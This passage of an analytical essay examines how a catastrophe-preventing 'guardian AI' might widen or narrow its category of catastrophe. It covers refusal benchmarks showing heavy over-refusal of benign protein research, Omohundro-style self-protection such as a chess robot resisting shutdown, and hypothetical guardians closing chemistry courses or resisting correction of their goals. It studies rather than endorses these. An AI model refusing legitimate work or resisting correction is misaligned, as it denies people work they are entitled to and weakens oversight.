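The most relevant measurements for a guardian AI come from biology. In May 2026, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in groups of three, with the same kind of task for a different protein in each prompt. In one group, the "benign" protein was an ordinary human one, the "borderline" protein came from the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, and the "dual-use" protein was a bacterial toxin under strict US controls.

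The models refused anywhere from under 1% to about 95% of the prompts. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. At that ratio, if another company's model refused 10% of a set of prompts, an Anthropic model would refuse about 70%. This estimate is very uncertain, and the researchers' more cautious method gives a range of 39% to 90% for the Anthropic model.

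Almost all of Anthropic's refusals cited its safety policy in a few standard forms, which suggests that a separate filter blocked the prompts, rather than the model considering each one. When the researchers changed the system prompt on a smaller set of requests, the refusal rates of two Anthropic models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models varied by 27 to 87 points. A separate filter may therefore keep a threshold steady when instructions change, even if it is too broad.

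Weidener and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 on identical prompts using Youden's J, the refusal rate for dual-use prompts minus the refusal rate for benign ones. A model that refused every dual-use prompt and no benign ones would have a J of 1. J was 65% lower for Opus 4.7 than for the earlier versions, most likely because its filter blocked more benign prompts. Opus 4.7 was no better at detecting dual-use prompts.

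This comparison is one of the closest things to a record of how a threat category changed between versions of a deployed system. However, the change probably reflects a company's decision to change a filter rather than the gradual effect of any of the three proposed routes. The comparison also counts refusing a dual-use prompt as a success, although those prompts described legitimate research. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could be part of a treatment.

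Anthropic has also moved its biology filters in the other direction, cutting blocks on Claude Fable 5 by 85%, as Constantin described. In late November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep pace with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company is waiting for its misuse filters to improve.

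### Re-running old cases

A company that wants to keep a model's category from shifting needs something outside the model to check it against. The simplest option is a fixed set of old cases, re-run on every new version. Weidener and colleagues fixed the wording of their prompts before testing any model, so later versions can be tested on exactly the same prompts.

They also wrote 15 prompts that any well-designed model should refuse. Each asked for practical help in making something more harmful and mentioned no medical or defensive purpose. Kimi K2.6 refused all of them every time, but it also refused about 95% of the 141 ordinary research prompts. Even if those refusals included every borderline and dual-use prompt, it must have refused at least about 85% of the benign ones. Operators who tested only dangerous prompts would therefore have missed that it refused too broadly.

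A small set of prompts can miss small changes. The researchers asked each of the 15 prompts five times, for 75 answers. A model with a 3% chance of getting each answer wrong would still have about a one in ten chance of a perfect score.

The scoring can change even when the test cases stay the same. Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind RefusalBench, later tested Claude Opus 4.8 with a different panel of AI judges. The company also calculates J differently on its public results page, using the prompts that a model should always refuse instead of the dual-use ones. Someone comparing this J with the original study's could mistake a new formula for a change in the model. Similarly, Dai and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't repeat", and needed an almost entirely new list when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1.

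Al Hasan and Biswas found that two AI judges largely agreed on how often models refused harmless requests, but differed substantially on how often models gave harmful answers. Changing the judge may therefore have little effect on the measured rate of mistaken refusals but make the measured rate of harmful answers unreliable. Operators can limit this problem by keeping the old answers and having the new judge rescore them.

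### Harmless requests that look harmful

Developers also measure false alarms with sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the 250 in XSTest. These benchmarks work best near a category's boundary, where it would begin to widen.

However, leading models now do so well on XSTest that it barely distinguishes them. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists XSTest scores from 0.95 to 0.99 for six models from different companies. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, the same models scored from 0.40 to 0.98.

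High scores on general look-alikes also don't guarantee good judgement in a specialised field. Half a year after the Institute collected those scores, RefusalBench found very large differences in how often models refused research prompts about proteins. Developers may also train their models on a public benchmark or very similar cases. The models could then learn to answer those requests while remaining too strict about others.

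Tests with look-alike requests provide some evidence of stability. Al Hasan and Biswas compared generations of the Llama and Qwen families on harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of text about social groups. Llama's refusal rate rose from 6.6% in Llama-2-7B to 8.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen's stayed low throughout. They suggest that each developer's aims in safety training influence refusals more than the model's size or architecture. If so, a developer's consistent aims may help keep its models' refusals stable. But the audit covered only a few generations per family, and the difference between the families wasn't statistically significant.

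### Fresh labels and real outcomes

A fixed set of cases becomes outdated, so developers also need people to label new ones. Regularly adding new labels can correct a model before small errors add up, as the calculations on retraining showed. But people disagree about borderline cases even when they have careful definitions.

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked five people with experience in language research to label 200 texts. The labellers judged separately whether each text used offensive language, whether its author intended harm, and whether it contained usable instructions for causing harm. On average, two labellers agreed about language on 70% of the texts, about intention on 71% and about instructions on 83%. The researchers had deliberately included many difficult texts, so agreement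 would probably be higher on ordinary ones.

Averaging more labels reduces the effect of these disagreements, but it doesn't correct a change in standards that the labellers share, such as one caused by seeing few serious cases. Showing labellers some cases again without telling them, as in the study of writing style, could reveal such a change.

Feedback on real outcomes would keep a category stable better, because it depends on what happened and not on anyone's opinion. In the experiments on human judgement, feedback stopped people from widening a category when clear cases became rare. But a misuse filter, like a guardian, rarely gets such feedback on the requests it blocks.

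Investigators could provide some feedback by checking a random sample of blocked requests. They might confirm, for instance, that an order came from a real laboratory with a good reason to place it. This would help measure false alarms, although a legitimate laboratory can still employ someone who is planning an attack.

Misses are harder to measure when real threats are rare. If 10,000 approved orders led to no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million attack-free orders, and an attack might come years after the order that made it possible.

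### Defining catastrophe with numbers

Lawmakers have tried to define catastrophe more exactly by setting numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

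The numbers limit vertical expansion, so a laboratory fire that injures three students doesn't qualify, however rare larger disasters have become. The list of ways limits horizontal expansion, but it also excludes catastrophes that don't involve advanced AI, so a guardian AI would need a broader list.

SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for how bad an outcome has to be, but not for how likely. It gives no numerical values for "foreseeable" and "material", so the evidence needed to call something a catastrophic risk could fall while the figure of 50 people stayed the same. Adding a minimum probability would help only if the system estimated probabilities reliably, because a system that came to overestimate the chance of a poisoning could still treat a chemistry course as a catastrophic risk.

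Inflation can also widen a category defined by a fixed sum of money, even if its wording stays the same. At 3% inflation, $1 billion buys about half as much after 24 years. Unless lawmakers adjust the threshold, disasters about half as destructive would then meet it.

A written definition can anchor a model's category only if the model applies it. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge texts from four collections under the same three criteria of language, intention and instructions, given one at a time. They were most interested in texts that should get different verdicts under two criteria. For example, "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" suggests a harmful intention but contains no instructions, yet Llama-3.1-70B judged it unsafe under both criteria.

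The models had particular trouble separating intention from instructions. In a collection of real conversations with chatbots, they got both verdicts right for only 6% to 17% of the texts where the two criteria called for different verdicts. Tossing a coin for each verdict would get both right 25% of the time, while a model that always gave the same verdict under both criteria would never get both right. In the other three collections, the models got both right for 22% to 53% of such texts. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were better at separating offensive language from instructions, getting 50% to 86% right across the four collections.

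GPT-4.1 rated each text on six features, such as how much practical detail it contained, and fixed formulas turned the ratings into the labels this study treated as correct. In the sample of 200 texts, these labels matched the majority of the human labellers 82% of the time for language, 84% for intention and 98% for instructions, so errors in the labels probably explain only part of the poor results. The four models are also older than the leading models of late 2026, which may follow definitions better.

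Zhang and colleagues didn't test numerical definitions, and a limit of 50 deaths may be easier to apply than a judgement about someone's intentions. Researchers could adapt the method by asking a model to judge the same laboratory orders under limits of 50 and 50,000 deaths. If its verdicts hardly changed where they should, the model would be relying on a general impression of danger, and the number in its instructions would do little to keep its category from shifting.

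## What this means for an AI that prevents catastrophes

Most deployed systems that researchers have tracked can do little more than decline a request. Two proposals much older than today's chatbots suggest how much more power a guardian AI might have.

### The Sysop and the AI Nanny

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a "Sysop Scenario", in which a superintelligent AI becomes the operating system of the Solar System. People could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but if someone tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the attempt would fail, like a program that a computer stops for an "illegal operation". Yudkowsky worried that if many superintelligent AIs ran their own communities instead, one of them would sooner or later attack the others. He also worried that if every community had perfect defences, nobody could rescue conscious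 beings that a community's rulers created and tortured. He wrote that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness", meaning that an AI with so much power would not have to interfere constantly.

The AI Nanny that Goertzel proposed would be less powerful and would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Until then, it would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals and against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also have to prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. That category could easily widen, because it has no minimum for how serious or likely the threat must be, and almost any advance in computing might threaten the Nanny one day.

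According to the online reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making such a system safe would mean solving most of the problems of making any superintelligent AI safe.

### Overreach without drift

The usual argument that a guardian AI would exceed its task is based on how systems pursue goals, not on how they categorize catastrophes. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that almost all advanced goal-seeking systems will try to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract this. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess, which would try to stop anyone from switching it off because it can't play while it is off.

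An AI that prevents catastrophes could overreach even if its category of catastrophe never widened. Suppose its only goal is to minimise the chance that a single event kills a million people, and that closing every chemistry course would cut that chance from 1 in 10,000 a year to 0.9999 in 10,000. It would close the courses, because its goal gives no weight to the harm to students.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the reasoning more carefully. For a guardian, the argument needs roughly these assumptions:

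- The system has preferences about how the world turns out, and doesn't just sort cases.
- It always chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.
- Nothing else it values outweighs what it would gain from more control.
- It has the chance to take more control and the ability to succeed.
- Its developers haven't reliably trained the tendency out of it.

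Tarsney calls the assumption about expected utility "substantive" and is sceptical of arguments that every sufficiently optimised agent must satisfy it. Tarsney also proves that power doesn't always predict what agents will choose even if they do satisfy it, because nobody can rank all their options by power without knowing their final goals. Power is a better predictor for agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, as the Sysop and the AI Nanny would.

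Goertzel replies that Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary, so they apply to an AI that competes with rivals of similar strength, which the Nanny wouldn't have. But Omohundro had already argued in his talk that an AI that improves itself would look for every possible weakness and try to remove it, whereas rivals punish only the weaknesses they can currently exploit. The Nanny's inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence might prevent this, if it held. Tarsney's version of the argument doesn't depend on competition.

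### Why a prevented catastrophe teaches so little

When the guardian blocks an order, no attack follows, whether or not the order was part of a plot. The absence of an attack therefore doesn't change the probability that the order was part of one.

When the guardian lets an order through, however, an attack may follow, so operators who rely on outcomes will learn about some misses but almost no false alarms. They could find false alarms by letting a random sample of blocked orders go ahead, but nobody would want to do that with orders that might lead to a pandemic.

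A simple rule shows how much this matters. Suppose each miss that operators trace lowers the guardian's threshold by one step, and each false alarm they trace raises it by a smaller step. The threshold settles where

misses traced × step down = false alarms traced × step up

The guardian that screened 1,000 orders missed 20 of the 100 plots and blocked 45 of the 900 harmless orders. If the step down is 2.25 times the step up and operators trace every error, its threshold is already stable, because the 20 misses lower it as much as the 45 wrongly blocked orders raise it (20 × 2.25 = 45). The table shows where the threshold settles in other conditions, with sensitivity unchanged.

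| Orders that are plots | Misses traced | False alarms traced | Plots caught | Harmless orders blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | All | All | 80% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | All | 1 in 16 | 95% | 20% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 4 | All | 67% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | All | 32% | 0.15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | All | 1 in 16 | 61% | 1.4% |

Hidden false alarms widen the category, as the second row shows. But success has the opposite effect, because once plots are rare, few misses occur to lower the threshold. In the last row, the guardian therefore blocks less readily than it did at the start, even though operators trace only one false alarm in 16. It would become readier to block than at the start only if they traced fewer than about one in 110, which could easily happen with a real guardian. If they traced none, every miss would lower the threshold and nothing would raise it.

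Overseers who react more strongly to a miss than to a false alarm would have a similar effect. In the rule, making the step down 250 times the step up has the same result as tracing only one false alarm in 110. Overseers could plausibly react this unevenly, but that is a guess.

Goertzel's ban on actions that most people would oppose might supply some of the missing feedback, since students would complain about losing their chemistry course. But if the guardian claimed that the course would have led to a mass poisoning, the students could not easily prove the guardian wrong.

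### Which steps have evidence

The whole argument that a successful guardian's category would widen is a chain, and some of its links are much stronger than others.

| Step | Support | What could happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Clear threats become rare among the guardian's cases | Follows if the guardian works | Plotters disguise their orders, so the remaining threats look milder than they are |
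| Rarity makes the guardian count milder cases | Fairly good for people without feedback; mixed for language models | It becomes stricter, as people with feedback do |
| Nobody corrects the false alarms | Follows for blocked cases that nobody investigates | Investigators find enough of them to hold the threshold |
| Raters and overseers prefer alarms | Mostly conjecture | They tire of alarms, as chatbot users tire of refusals |
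| Retraining adds the errors together | Theory, and experiments on other categories | Errors cancel, or rare kinds of threat drop out of the labels |

If obvious plots always fail, the remaining plots will be subtle ones, such as those that use disguised orders. An AI that became more suspicious of ordinary-looking orders might therefore be responding correctly, but someone who saw only its verdicts could mistake this for concept creep.

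A guardian fitted to a world with few threats may come to miss real ones. This possibility, from the last column, is at least as serious a danger as widening. In the table of thresholds, a guardian whose operators trace every error catches only 32% of plots once these are rare. That rate is sensible if a miss is about twice as bad as a false alarm, but disastrous if a miss means a pandemic. Omohundro's talk describes how a maximising agent might narrow its own goals. If its utility function (the formula that scores outcomes) took up a lot of space, the agent might delete parts it expected never to use. Omohundro thinks this unlikely, but the instructions for recognising smallpox would be a natural candidate after a century without the disease.

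Narrowing is also harder to notice than widening. A university knows when the guardian has closed its course. But if the number of blocks falls, operators can't tell from the figures whether threats have declined or the guardian has stopped recognising them. A single missed catastrophe could kill more people than decades of needless blocks, and might leave nobody to correct the threshold.

### Drift without a goal

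Drift doesn't require any of Tarsney's assumptions. Suppose a classifier sorts orders into "catastrophe" and "other", and a lock connected to it follows the rule "block whatever is a catastrophe". If retraining moves the chemistry course into "catastrophe", the lock will block it. No one could find the fault by reading the rule, because the rule hasn't changed.

Such a system would at least not resist correction. Operators could restore last year's weights and the course would reopen, whereas an agent of the kind Omohundro describes might try to stop them. The two faults can also combine. A classifier with too wide a category of catastrophe blocks the orders that reach it, but an agent that tried to minimise catastrophes under the same definition might watch the students, discourage them from studying chemistry and seek the power to do both.

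### Whether a coherent agent would protect its goal

Omohundro's argument also gives a reason to expect less drift in more advanced systems. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending money without ending up better off. Omohundro says an agent avoids all such losses only if it behaves as though it maximised expected utility, so a self-improving AI would tend to make itself coherent in this sense.

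A coherent agent would then want to keep its goal. Suppose a guardian wants to prevent pandemics and foresees that its next version will have a wider category of catastrophe. That version would use some of its robots to close chemistry courses, and so prevent fewer pandemics. The guardian would try to stop the change because it is a loss by its current goal. Drift would mainly be a problem for systems that are too incoherent to protect their goals.

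There are good objections to the first half of this. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a rule for making choices that protects an agent from exploitation even if it has no preference at all between some options. It adds that many utility functions are too complicated for any agent to maximise exactly. *Absolutist AI* (2023) discusses a system whose training punishes it for taking too great a risk of killing, whatever the benefit. Such a system would lose reward if it maximised the expected value of outcomes, so its training wouldn't push it to do that. Developers could similarly punish a guardian for closing harmless laboratories, even when a closure slightly reduced the risk of a pandemic.

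Experiments on current agents only partly support the argument. *Technical Report* (2025), which introduced a simulated stock-trading task, found that every agent it evaluated tended to drift from its assigned goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the task with newer models. Each model had instructions to maximise profit but received messages and news urging it to cut emissions instead. Drift was scored from 0 (the whole budget in stocks that served the goal) to 1 (the whole budget in stocks that didn't). The newer models stayed at or very near 0 over 30 rounds.

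The result changed when newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted, and several of them continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted the drift consistently across the tests. In one version, most models recognised the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong ones the older model had bought. A guardian that inherited a predecessor's records might likewise judge new orders correctly but leave the old bans in force. However, Menon and colleagues measured which goal an agent pursued, not where it drew the boundary of a category.

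Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently or at random. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the random part. This measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. In one version of the calculation for a yes-or-no verdict, a guardian that wrongly blocks a harmless action with probability p has an average squared error of p, of which p² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance. The incoherent share is therefore 1 − p. If the guardian blocks the action one time in five, 80% of its error is random. If concept creep raises that to nine times in ten, only 10% is random and the other 90% is consistent.

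The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned or acted for longer. Bigger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as incoherent or somewhat more so on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AIs to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are well behind today's best. If the pattern holds, an AI that worked on long and difficult cases to prevent catastrophes would be less coherent than Omohundro's agent, and nobody could count on it to protect its category of catastrophe from change.

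Even a coherent agent would have to notice the change to prevent it. Suppose a guardian compares each new version of itself with the last one and can't detect a change of 1% or less in the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe. If every version lowers the number by 1%, a threshold of a million deaths falls to about 366,000 after 100 versions and to about 43 after 1,000. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this. An exact written goal would too, and Omohundro expects advanced systems to write their goals out explicitly for this reason, but a category learned from examples has no exact text to copy.

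Writing the goal out could also preserve a mistake. If every labelled threat involved a laboratory and a toxic substance, the guardian would have to decide whether its goal was to prevent mass deaths or to prevent that combination. If it chose the combination, it would protect the wrong goal as carefully as it would have protected the right one. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) says that a chess robot would resist a change that made it value checkers as well, because it would end up playing less chess. A guardian whose category had included chemistry courses from the start would likewise resist having them removed. Coherence therefore protects against drift but makes a category that is already too broad harder to correct. Goertzel proposes that the Nanny stay open to suggestions that it has misread its goals, but admits that it might misread that instruction too.

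### When a wider category is the right one

An AI that prevents catastrophes would also be dangerous if it never extended its category of catastrophe. *Concept Extrapolation*, a short introduction by Franklin, Gorman, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues (2023), describes a hypothetical police AI that learned the old definition of death, in which a person dies when the heart stops. It would arrest heart surgeons for every transplant. The definition used to work because a stopped heart always came with permanent unconsciousness and a decaying brain. Surgery made it possible to stop a heart without the other two, so the old definition now counts some living patients as dead.

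They call this separation model splintering. The remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend a concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. They say only concepts with a mathematical definition never splinter. A legal limit of 50 deaths therefore offers less protection than it seems to, because "death" can splinter even though the number can't.

Widening the category is justified, rather than creep, if the new case shares the feature that made the old cases matter, and not just features that happened to accompany it. An engineered fungus that could kill millions shares that feature with an engineered virus, while a chemistry course has only the laboratory and the chemicals in common with the old cases. New facts about the world can justify a new verdict, but a long run of mild cases can't, because those cases provide no evidence about the one being judged.

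Franklin and colleagues consider continual retraining essential for keeping concepts up to date, but retraining is also one way a category could drift. Operators would need to know, for each new kind of case, whether the guardian had extended its category for a good reason.

Sometimes several ways of extending the category fit the old examples equally well. *Reward splintering for AI design* suggests taking a conservative mix of them, with the AI checking with people at first. It isn't obvious which choice is conservative for a guardian, because blocking an action may be the cautious choice if the concern is disease, but not if the concern is power. A short delay while people review the case will often do little harm either way. Yudkowsky proposed a related safeguard for AIs that improve themselves. A system that normally made 1,000 improvements a day would stop once it had made 50,000 that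 no programmer had checked. A guardian could have a similar limit on how many new kinds of case it blocked before someone reviewed them.

### One experiment, judged both ways

Suppose a university applies to study a newly discovered fungus that kills frogs. The team wants to grow it at several temperatures to find out whether a warmer climate would help it spread. The guardian learned its category of catastrophe from plots involving viruses, and none of its examples involves a fungus. Its rule is to block any experiment with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills a million people, and it blocks this one.

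In one history, hospitals had just reported that a close relative of the fungus was infecting patients, so the guardian raised its estimate of the risk from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 20,000. This extension is justified because the rule is the same as before, the new fact explains the verdict, and a fungus that kills millions of people is a catastrophe for the same reason as a virus that does. The guardian should also lift the block if the laboratory improves its containment enough to bring the risk back under the limit.

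In the other history, there was no such report, and the estimate is still 1 in 10 million. Five years ago the guardian approved a very similar study of another frog fungus. Since then it has seen almost only mild cases, and it now blocks anything riskier than 1 in 50 million. The university receives the same refusal as in the first history, but here the cause is creep.

The operators can tell the two histories apart by giving the guardian the five-year-old application again. It should still approve that study in the first history, provided the hospital report has no bearing on the older fungus, but it will block the study in the second. Asking the guardian for its estimate of the risk would also help, as long as its estimates haven't drifted.

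A third possibility is that the fungus could never infect a person but might wipe out most of the world's frogs. Every catastrophe in the guardian's training killed people, so the guardian can't tell from its labels whether losing the frogs would count as one. More research on the fungus wouldn't help, because the question is what people want the guardian to prevent, so the guardian should ask them. If they decide that the loss would count, the operators can record the decision and the reasons, and use them to check the guardian's verdict when someone applies to study a fungus that kills salmon.
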